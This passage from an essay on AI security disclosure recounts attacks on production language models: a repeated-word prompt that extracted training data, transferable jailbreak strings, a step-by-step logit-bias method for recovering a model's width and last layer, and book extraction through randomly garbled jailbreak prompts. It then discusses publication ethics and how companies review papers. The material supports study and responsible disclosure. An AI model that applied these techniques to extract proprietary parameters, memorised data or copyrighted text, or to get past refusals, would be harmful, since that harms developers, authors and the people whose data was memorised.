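OpenAI responded by blocking the prompt, and according to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, it had begun to filter prompts containing a repeated token by the time the paper came out. A reporter who tried the attack for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* got a refusal. A test through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, described in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, suggested that the block did not yet cover every way of accessing the model.

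Within days, ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a violation of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. *ChatGPT will take serious offense* (Chakravarti, 2023) pointed out that OpenAI's written rules, last updated in March, did not specifically forbid such requests. Few users had a reason to care, but a researcher checking whether the flaw still existed might now be breaking the rules.

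Nasr and his co-authors doubted that such a block would be enough. In their blog post they distinguished an exploit, which is a particular way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. Here the exploit was the repeated word, and the vulnerabilities were that ChatGPT had memorised much of its training data and that a prompt could push it out of its trained behaviour. A filter for repeated words leaves both vulnerabilities in place. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed successor to the paper, describes two attacks that undo a model's chat training, which supports the team's point that one vulnerability can have several exploits.

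### The Carnegie Mellon jailbreaks: a few days' notice

While Nasr's team was still working out what it had found, Nasr and his teammate Carlini co-wrote a paper that gave companies far less time. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues described an automatic way to produce strings of characters that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests. They built the strings using models with downloadable weights and found that many transferred, meaning they also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

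The paper came out on Thursday 27 July 2023. Metz (2023), writing in the *New York Times*, reported that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. The companies' public replies were polite and promised no particular fix:

- Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that the company was researching ways to stop such attacks and that "there is more work to be done".
- Hannah Wong of OpenAI said that the company appreciated the disclosure and was consistently working to make its models more robust.
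- Elijah Lawal of Google said that Bard already had important guardrails, which the company would continue to improve.

The short notice makes more sense given how little the companies could have done with more time. They could block the strings in the paper, but nobody knew how to block the method, which could produce new strings indefinitely. Zico Kolter, a co-author, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution". In the repeated-word case, OpenAI could at least stop the known exploit, and only one company had to act.

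Zou and colleagues also argued that publication added little danger because the method was easy to implement, similar techniques were already in the literature, and people were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand. The researchers released their code but withheld some of the strings they had found. This would not have stopped anyone who could run the code, but it left everyone else with fewer strings to copy.

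Even so, a few more weeks might have helped a little. Willison, in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reported that one of the published strings worked when he tried it on ChatGPT. OpenAI had evidently not blocked it yet, although blocking known strings was the one thing it could do quickly.

### Finding a model's width from its scores

The next target was the model itself. By 2023 the leading companies had stopped publishing even the size of their models. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that outsiders could use the companies' programming interfaces to recover a model's hidden dimension, which is one measure of its size, and in some cases a whole layer of its weights.

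To choose the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, h. The length of this list, d, is the model's width, which gives a rough indication of its total size. The last layer then multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · h

These scores are the logits described earlier. W is very tall, with one row per token and only d columns. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while d ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models, whose details are public.

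A toy model with five tokens and a width of 2 shows how the scores reveal the width. Suppose the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (1, 2). The first token's score is then the first hidden number, the third token's score is the sum of the two hidden numbers, and so on. An attacker sends four prompts:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0, 5) |
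| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5, 0) |
| D | (4, 3) | (4, 3, 7, 5, 10) |

The attacker sees only the last column, but can notice that C's scores are B's minus A's and that D's are A's plus B's. Five scores could vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two because the model computes them all from two hidden numbers. However many prompts the attacker sends, every score will be a mixture of A's and B's, so the width must be 2.

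The general argument is just as short. Put the scores from n prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q, and put the matching hidden vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix H. Then Q = W · H. The number of independent columns in a matrix is its rank, and the rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor. W has d columns, so

rank(Q) ≤ d

The two are equal if W and H both have rank d, which almost always happens once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts. The attacker therefore keeps sending prompts until the rank stops rising.

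Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is ever an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore uses the singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in which the columns vary and how much they vary in each. These amounts are called singular values. For the four prompts above, they are 17.6, 5.9, 0 and 0, but rounding errors might turn the zeros into something like 0.001. The attacker finds the biggest proportional drop, here between the second and third values, and counts the values before it.

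The researchers checked the method on models whose width was public. For a model with a width of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values rose with each query and stopped rising at about 2,048. The only real discrepancy was for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but which the method measured at 757. The researchers found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same data reveals W, the model's last layer, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. In the toy case, the attacker can write the scores for A and B as the two columns of a matrix, which equals W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, G. The scores alone can't determine G, because a model with W · G as its last layer, and with its hidden vectors adjusted to compensate, would give exactly the same scores. The attack doesn't recover the earlier layers, because they are not linear.

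### Getting the scores, and what it cost

No commercial interface simply listed all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, where a log-probability is the token's score minus an amount that is the same for every token. The interface also had a setting called logit bias, which let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these two features were enough:

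1. Send a prompt and note the most likely token, which serves as a reference.
2. Send the prompt again, adding a large bias, say 40, to four other tokens. They now appear in the top five along with the reference.
3. Compare the log-probabilities. If a boosted token is 33 above the reference, then without the bias it would be 7 below.
4. Repeat with the next four tokens until there are enough scores.

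To find the width, the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than the width itself, and not for the whole vocabulary. The researchers tried this on five OpenAI models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
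| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. Carlini and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker could steal exact parameters from a large commercial model at all, which most specialists, including themselves, had thought impractical. They did not claim the attack was dangerous in itself and saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer.

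### A paper negotiated with its target

According to their blog post on the attack, the researchers had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They built a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variation of the attack worked there. Google changed its interface after the 90-day window, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month.

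OpenAI was much more involved than it had been with the ChatGPT paper. It gave permission before the researchers extracted anything, and one of its employees was an author. The paper omitted the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. The researchers did not recover the last layer of either model, and they deleted the data from the attack. They published the widths of the other three models because OpenAI had retired them.

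The need for permission also limited which commercial models the team could test. It could get advance approval for only five, all from OpenAI. Nine of the fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but the measurements did not include it.

OpenAI's agreement with one team did not bind anybody else. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, at the University of Southern California, had discovered the same weakness independently. In the same month, their paper *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They had collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores, and the singular values fell sharply somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They settled on 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and because faulty outputs make a model look wider than it is. This was an educated guess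 about a slightly different version of the model, so OpenAI's request preserved some uncertainty, but not much.

### What the restriction cost attackers and customers

Google and OpenAI both limited the use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can still see which token the model picks. If the model starts picking a token once its bias reaches 7, that token's score must have been 7 below the top score. Finding that point takes several tries, so the best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per score, while the original needed one query for every four scores. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack became about ten times as expensive overall. The $200 measurement would then cost about $2,000, which might deter a student but not a rival company.

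Finlayson and colleagues thought the protection was even weaker. In the toy example, an attacker who has the scores for A and B needs only two of the five scores for a new prompt and can calculate the other three. For a model with a width of 4,096, they estimated that a similar shortcut would reduce the queries needed for a complete set of scores from 25,000 to 800. One person could do the initial work and publish it for everyone else to use.

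The change also made the service less useful to customers. Developers used logit bias to ban words, to make a model's output follow a fixed format, or to imitate the effect of further training. They could still use logit bias and request probabilities, but a developer who banned certain words could no longer count on seeing the probabilities of the remaining ones in the same request. Removing logit bias would have stopped the attack completely, but it would have hurt these users more. Anthropic's models were never vulnerable to the attack because it had never offered logit bias, which also meant its customers had never had the feature's benefits.

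Finlayson and colleagues cared more about a use that few customers had discovered. The set of all scores a model can produce is its signature. If the scores for a prompt change but still fit the old signature, the company has probably altered its hidden instructions or retrained part of the model. If they no longer fit, it has retrained the last layer too. Customers could therefore detect unannounced changes, which would also help researchers who want to know why an attack has stopped working. For this reason, Finlayson and colleagues advised companies to leave the interface alone, arguing that a model's width was of little use to a competitor.

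On the evidence of early 2024, they had a good case, because the restriction took a useful tool from customers to protect a number that had only modest value. But OpenAI and Google also had to consider how others might extend the attack. Teaching slides from USC INK Lab, a research group at the same university, describe later work that recovers more of a model's parameters. It relies on the scores lying only on the surface of an ellipse within the space they span.

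### Whole books from newer models

None of these attacks still works, because the companies have replaced the models and changed the interfaces. The best recent evidence on extraction is *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), in which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover copyrighted books from four commercial models released in 2025.

Their method had two phases. They first gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known jailbreak that sends many randomly garbled versions of the instruction until one works. If a model's answer reproduced at least 60% of the next few words of the book in an unbroken run, they moved to the second phase and kept asking it for more.

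To measure success, they calculated how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Garbled instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
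| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the researchers used different settings for each model. This book was also unusually easy to extract. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. All four companies have since released newer models, so Carlini's warning about generalising from GPT-2 applies here too.

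Ahmed and colleagues followed the same timetable as the ChatGPT paper. On 9 September 2025 they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that they would publish after 90 days. All but xAI acknowledged the message. On 29 November the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product, though they did not say that their report was the reason. On 9 December, after the 90 days had passed, the method still worked on some of the systems. They published in January 2026 anyway, arguing that publishing was now responsible. They released full comparisons between a model's output and the original only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are both out of copyright.

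Other researchers have tried to extract the reasoning that companies hide from their customers. Willison's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes a paper reporting that a weaker model from the same company could be made to reveal a stronger model's hidden reasoning.

The book results also expose developers to legal risk that a filter can't undo. In two American lawsuits over training on copyrighted works, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had no convincing evidence that the models could reproduce their books. A German court found that a model can infringe copyright both by memorising a work and by reproducing it, though that ruling is under appeal. A paper showing that nearly all of a novel can be recovered from a model could be useful evidence in a later case, even if the developer fixes the flaw before publication.

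## When publishing an attack reduces harm and when it adds to it

The researchers who recovered whole books from commercial models published their results while the method still worked on some of those models. Publishing an attack that still works can protect people or endanger them, depending on the flaw, the developer and who else knows about the flaw.

One argument for publishing attacks is that defenders can't repair a flaw or test a defence against it if they don't know about it. Publication also exposes false claims of security, as when Tramèr and his co-authors broke thirteen defences. And if attackers already know about a flaw, secrecy only hides it from everybody else. Carlini believes security science should be open by default.

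People who favour restraint reply that some flaws have no fix for years, that a paper can give an attack to people who could never have devised it, and that many attack papers teach defenders very little. Whether these claims are true depends on the flaw, and a simple calculation helps show which facts matter most.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the harm from a flaw equals the misuses per month multiplied by the months until the developer fixes it. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration.

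While the flaw is secret, a few attackers know about it and misuse it twice a month. Once it is public, more people can exploit it, and misuse rises to ten times a month. But publication puts pressure on the developer, who fixes the flaw within one month. A developer who gets a private report takes three months to fix it, and one who hears nothing takes twelve months to discover and fix it.

| Flaw | What the finder does | Misuses per month | Months until fixed | Total misuses |
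|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixable | Publishes at once | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Fixable | Tells nobody | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Fixable | Notifies the developer first | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| No fix for 24 months | Publishes at once | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| No fix for 24 months | Tells nobody | 2 | 24 | 48 |

If the flaw can be fixed, saying nothing is the worst choice and telling the developer before publishing is the best. This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure. If nobody can fix the flaw for two years, publishing does five times as much harm as saying nothing.

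In this example, publication multiplies monthly misuse by five, so it reduces total misuse only if the fix arrives in less than a fifth of the time it would otherwise take. Publication cuts that time to a twelfth for the fixable flaw but doesn't shorten it for the other.

A fixed disclosure window prevents little misuse if the flaw remains unfixed long after the window ends. Suppose the finder notifies the developer, waits three months and then publishes although there is still no fix. At 2 misuses a month before publication and 10 a month afterwards, the total over 24 months is 2 × 3 + 10 × 21 = 216. Publishing immediately would lead to 10 × 24 = 240 misuses, so the wait prevents only 24.

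Many flaws in AI models may be lasting in this way. The jailbreak strings of 2023 were nearly so, because companies could block particular strings but not the method that produced them. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a decade of work had brought slow progress even on "toy" problems such as defending against tiny changes to images, so 24 months may be optimistic. According to Musser and colleagues, developers who can't fully repair a flaw may be more likely to leave the system online and only limit the damage.

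### What the numbers leave out

The most important omission is that people may stop relying on a system once they learn it is unsafe. If a company finds out that its email assistant follows instructions hidden in incoming messages, it can switch the assistant off, or cut its access to confidential files, long before the developer has a fix. Suppose that publishing the 24-month flaw leads customers to remove 80% of the opportunities for misuse. Misuses then fall from ten a month to two, the same as if the flaw had stayed secret, and any stronger reaction makes publication the better choice.

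Publishing an attack so that people can stop using the vulnerable system helps only when the people in danger control whether it is used. The victims of a jailbreak are usually third parties, such as the targets of a fraud, who can't switch the system off. Neither can a private person whose phone number is in a model's training data.

The calculation also assumes that publication wouldn't speed up the fix for the 24-month flaw, but it could, because outsiders can't work on a problem they don't know about. At ten misuses a month, publication would do less harm than silence if it led to a fix within 4.8 months, since 10 × 4.8 = 48. That would be difficult, because researchers have failed to solve the problem in ten years. But publication may also help protect later models, as Carlini's paper on GPT-2 was meant to, and the calculation leaves out this benefit.

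A flaw may not stay secret, either. If other attackers discover the 24-month flaw after a year and misuse rises to ten a month, silence leads to 2 × 12 + 10 × 12 = 144 misuses. That is 96 fewer than with publication, half the earlier difference.

Finally, the calculation gives every misuse the same weight, whether it reveals an email address or helps someone build a weapon. It also treats each flaw as an isolated case, although developers learn from how finders usually behave. If the developer didn't expect publication to follow a private report, it might take longer than the three months in the calculation, which was Schneier's argument for maintaining the threat of publication.

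### What determines whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), both at the University of Oxford, identified the conditions that would determine numbers like these in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They borrowed the idea of a balance between offence and defence from international relations, where scholars had applied it to weapons such as the machine gun, and used it to analyse knowledge. They considered only whether publication increases or reduces deliberate misuse, so a paper that makes misuse worse could still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic benefits.

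Attackers gain nothing from a paper if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from one another, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. The two reject the common excuse that another team would soon have published the same result. If every team reasoned that way, every team would publish, so researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce. OpenAI persuaded one team to withhold a model's width, but a second team that had made no such agreement published an estimate.

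Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some don't follow research, some wouldn't understand it, and some lack the money or equipment to apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. The boundaries of the zone depend on what the researchers release:

- A new idea helps highly skilled attackers who had not quite reached it themselves.
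- Code helps less skilled attackers, since skilled ones could rebuild it from the paper.
- Trained weights help attackers who can't afford to train a model.

Publishing a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot lets people with no skill use the attack. Defensive research can help attackers too, because they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

Defenders, too, benefit only if the paper tells them something new that they can apply. A warning helps little when the danger is obvious, but it helps a lot when the paper reveals one of a system's many hidden flaws. The benefit also depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to deploy everywhere. For example, a website's owner can fix a flaw for all visitors at once, but fixing a faulty lock model requires a visit to every door that has one.

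The factors give different answers for two of the attacks from 2023:

| Factor | Repeated-word attack on ChatGPT | Transferable jailbreak strings |
|---|---|---|
| Did attackers already have the knowledge? | Partly. Users had noticed the odd output but not that it was training data. | Partly. People were already sharing jailbreaks written by hand. |
| Could they use the paper? | Yes, by pasting in a prompt. | Yes for the printed strings. Making new ones meant running the code. |
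| Did a solution exist? | A block on the prompt, but no cure for the memorisation. | A block on known strings only. |
| Could it reach all users? | Largely, because OpenAI ran the service. | Each company had to act separately. |

The repeated-word attack was therefore a good candidate for private notice followed by publication. The paper gave attackers a lot of help, but OpenAI could use the 90 days' notice to remove most of that benefit. The jailbreak strings were less useful to both sides, because attackers already had substitutes and the companies could do little with the information except start research.

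### Why the rules for software may not fit AI

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosure usually works for software. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers may well find them without help.

They contrast this with fields that have no easy defence. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks in one building after another. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the blueprint of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

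Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles exploiting a flaw in a lock more than a flaw in software, because it takes advantage of the way people deal with one another. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software patch can change.

Attackers can adapt to automatic detection, the usual defense against machine-generated fakes. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news for others to study. When they ran its articles through their own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Detecting faked voices might require monitoring telephone calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing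 AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Their argument applies only partly to attacks on AI models, since they were writing about people who use AI as a weapon. A flaw in a company's hosted model can be even easier to deal with than an ordinary software flaw. For example, customers did not have to install anything when Google and OpenAI restricted their interfaces to hide the width of their models. A flaw in what the model has learned is more like the master key, because the same training that makes the model useful also creates the weakness. Models with downloadable weights also resemble locks because nobody can replace every copy.

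The paper offers a framework and examples but doesn't measure how much misuse followed particular publications. It gives good reasons not to assume that publication helps defenders, but can't show how often publication hurts them.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

The argument about software's disclosure rules had started with a model rather than an attack. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news. It planned to release the versions in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing the software industry's phrase.

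Critics of OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 also drew on the software industry. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model to show that a malicious group could do so too. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first favored openness on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a similar model in full, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

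The comparison with a one-month delay assumes that someone is preparing a patch. OpenAI had no patch to wait for, because GPT-2 was working as designed. A delay could help only if others used the time to build detectors or prepare for fake text.

The students' copy showed that people with some expertise could reproduce the model, but not that everyone who might misuse it could. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers. A government running a disinformation campaign may employ researchers who could build such a model, while many smaller groups could only download one.

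OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have given others time to prepare, or misuse may have gone unnoticed, since good fake text is hard to spot. Without a comparable model that was released immediately and monitored in the same way, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

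Grover and Salesforce's model, both published in the same year as GPT-2, let users guide the text with details such as an article's title. This weakened the case of sceptics who had opposed delaying GPT-2's release because they thought its text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a line of research by what it is likely to lead to, not by the weaknesses of its first result.

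The eventual release also helped defenders in a way that had little to do with fake news, by giving Carlini and his co-authors a model to try their extraction attack on.

### Proposals for reviewing risky papers

Researchers had discussed withholding AI research before OpenAI tried it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a 2017 workshop at Oxford. Three of its 26 authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were also among the six people who wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement.

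Brundage and colleagues mostly asked questions, several of them directly about attacks on models. They asked whether papers on adversarial machine learning should go through a risk assessment before publication, or whether that would be premature while few critical systems relied on AI. They also asked whom someone who finds a flaw should notify, how much notice to give, and what the equivalent of a patch would be.

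Their most radical question was whether everyone should presume AI systems are vulnerable until proven secure. Private notice might then be unnecessary, because a new attack would only confirm what people should have assumed. Skipping notice is reasonable for an experimental defence that nobody uses. But knowing that attacks on a deployed model must exist is very different from having one that works, so the presumption does not remove the reason to warn the developer.

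Brundage and colleagues also pointed out that researchers can publish part of a finding. They might give a vague description, an outline of the method, the source code, or a trained model with a tutorial. Each successive option lowers the skill others need to reproduce the result. Security researchers already do this when they publish a demonstration that a flaw exists instead of a finished tool for exploiting it. A partial account can warn users without giving every reader a working attack, but other scientists may be unable to check the claim.

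A more detailed set of proposals came from the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups. It held two workshops in May 2020 with a Canadian research institute, which then produced its own report, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) followed a year later with six recommendations:

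1. Researchers should state what their paper contributes, what its consequences might be and how much computing power it took.
2. They should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders should review possible harms early, when a project is still easy to change.
4. They should praise staff who point out harms.
5. Conferences and journals should check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
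6. They should send risky papers to a separate panel with a wider range of expertise.

The separate panel matters most for attack research. Partnership on AI wanted researchers to be able to warn others about a vulnerability without making it easy to exploit. If a paper was good but risky, the panel would look for a way to publish it, for example by removing details, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to people the panel had vetted. The panel should not rely on the authors' list of dangers, because authors would then learn to leave out the worst ones.

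The Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggested giving papers a numerical score. Each possible harm would have a weight for its severity, and each reviewer would rate its likelihood from 0 to 5. In an invented example where weapons have a weight of 5 and fraud has a weight of 2, a reviewer who rated a jailbreak paper 2 for weapons and 4 for fraud would give it a score of 5 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 18. If the reviewers' average score exceeded a threshold, the journal could reject the paper, consult outside experts or impose stricter conditions.

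This score leaves out the benefit to defenders. A paper that exposed a serious flaw in a popular product would score badly for the same reasons that people needed the warning. Any workable score must subtract the harm that the paper is likely to prevent, which is at least as hard to estimate as the harm it causes.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also considered whether strict rules would drive risky research underground, where nobody would criticise it. It thought this unlikely, because researchers need respected publications to advance their careers. That may be true of academics in general, but it is a weak reassurance about jailbreaks, which people also post on social media for fun. A conference panel can do little about a paper that has been online for months, and Partnership on AI acknowledged that much AI research reaches the public without peer review.

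All three groups recognised that people could misuse the rules themselves. Brundage and colleagues warned companies not to cite misuse when they were really worried about competitors, and wanted anyone who restricted publication to give reasons in public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute feared that those with a stake in a model would suppress evidence of its risks in the name of responsible release. Partnership on AI suggested that authors might disclose any changes their employer made to a paper, but did not know how to enforce this.

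### Attack papers that teach little

The argument so far rests on the assumption that an attack paper contains something worth knowing. Rando (2025) complained in *Do not write that jailbreak paper* that most jailbreak papers do not. He compared the field to the contest around ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures on which research groups spent years trying to raise their scores. In his view, jailbreak researchers now compete for slightly higher success rates against models that everyone already knows how to break.

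Rando wanted conferences to accept a jailbreak paper only if it reveals a new kind of vulnerability, breaks a system its makers claim is robust, or examines a new situation, such as a model that can act on a user's behalf. He saw little value in another fictional scenario that gets a model to answer, another way of encoding the request, or a small change that lets an old attack bypass a patch.

Rando's example to follow was the research on buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites other parts of its memory. An early paper explained how to exploit this. By his account, the influential work that followed either found fundamentally different ways to exploit the weakness or developed defences, such as placing programs at unpredictable positions in memory, and academics did not publish hundreds of papers about further overflows.

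Rando objects to wasted effort, which is little reason for secrecy. A paper that improves a known attack by 5% teaches defenders almost nothing, but it also adds little for attackers if the older attack still works. The paper is more dangerous if a developer has blocked the older attack and the new version gets around the block. Users would then also learn from it that the fix has failed, which they have good reason to want to know even if the science is dull. A short notice to the developer and the public could provide that information without a conference paper.

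Rando published several objections from colleagues. One was that authors are bad at judging the importance of their own work, and he agreed that they should consult others before starting. Another was that minor papers train people who may later make major discoveries. He largely accepted this too, but thought that researchers should, whenever possible, choose problems where their work might make more difference.

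Others told him that models were becoming harder to break. Rando agreed that in practice they were, but attributed most of the improvement to other components that companies put around their models and that outsiders can't inspect. These components protect users from existing attacks, he wrote, but attackers have still broken every system in some way, and the secrecy makes it harder to measure progress on the underlying problem.

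## How companies decide what their researchers may publish

Rando addressed his advice to authors and conferences, but a researcher who works for a company usually needs its approval before submitting a paper to a conference. Most of what outsiders know about this publication review comes from disputes in which staff showed internal documents to reporters or spoke to them anonymously. This evidence overrepresents disputes, because reporters don't cover routine approvals.

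Google's process is the best documented. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020) drew on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) described an email listing the changes company lawyers had required in one paper.

### Who reads a draft, and for what

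A researcher submits a draft, and for some subjects must consult the company before starting work. Several kinds of staff may then read it.

| Reader at Google | What they look for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in the standard process | Pitfalls such as revealing trade secrets | Eight current and former employees, according to Dave and Dastin |
| Legal, policy and public relations staff, for listed subjects | Ethical, reputational, regulatory and legal problems | Internal web pages, according to Dave and Dastin |
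| Company lawyers | Legal risk and legal wording | A researcher's email, seen by Dastin and Dave; Google confirmed an edit but disputed the motive |
| Senior managers, sometimes just before publication | Tone | Correspondence that a source read to Dave and Dastin |
| Several approvers at Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 | Value to competitors | Seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web |

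The reviewers can approve a paper, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. Google has also told authors to take its name off a paper, which allows the work to be published but hides who paid for it.

None of these accounts mentions a reviewer asking whether attackers could use the paper, and the documents that reached reporters concern legal risk and reputation. Google's security staff may have checked for that without any reporter hearing of it, however, and Dave and Dastin were writing mainly about research on the social harms of AI.

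### The "sensitive topics" review

In 2020, Google began asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff about work on dozens of subjects, including face analysis, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Three employees said this began in June, though Dave and Dastin could not date the web page that explained it. The reason given on the page was that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

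Dave and Dastin did not list attacks on models among the subjects, but an attack paper could easily involve one of those subjects. For example, face recognition and self-driving cars are common targets for adversarial examples.

Dave and Dastin found three papers in which Google had asked authors to make its technology look less bad. One was about systems that recommend content, such as YouTube's. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results and lead to political polarisation. The published version instead said they could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

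The final paper also dropped every reference to Google's products, and it did not credit the Google researchers, for reasons that Dave and Dastin could not determine. According to one source, a paper on translation softened its reference to Google Translate's mistakes.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review was becoming "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment.

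### How lawyers changed an attack paper

The remaining paper was the one in which Carlini and his co-authors recovered passages of GPT-2's training text. It is the clearest case on record of a company editing attack research. Authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails before it came out in December 2020. The following February Carlini wrote to hundreds of colleagues to complain of "deeply insidious" edits. According to his email, the lawyers required the authors to:

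- replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks";
- delete the words "breach" and "sensitive";
- delete references to Google's technology;
- delete the finding that the model leaked copyrighted text.

Another source told Dave and Dastin that the draft had explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, and that the authors took this out after the review.

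Google replied that it had no objection to the subject. It said its lawyers had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately. That better explains the change to "breach", which has a legal meaning, than the change to "concerns", which doesn't. A company might reasonably object if its engineers announced that a breach had occurred. But the copyright finding was a result, so correcting the terminology would not have required deleting it.

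None of the reported edits changed the attack. The method and code were still published, so the review did not keep the technique from attackers. The edits left readers less informed about the legal consequences, which have since come up in lawsuits over training on copyrighted books.

### An approval that did not last

Google's approval of a paper was not always final. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Gebru, Mitchell's co-lead, and her colleagues wrote a paper on the known pitfalls of large language models. It surveyed harms and did not describe an attack. After the paper passed internal review, they submitted it to a conference.

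In November 2020 an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru that product leaders and others in the company had found the paper unacceptable. Gebru had a week to retract it or remove her name and those of several colleagues. Kacholia sent Gebru's manager a list of the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to her but not give her a copy. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the list included no specific edits.

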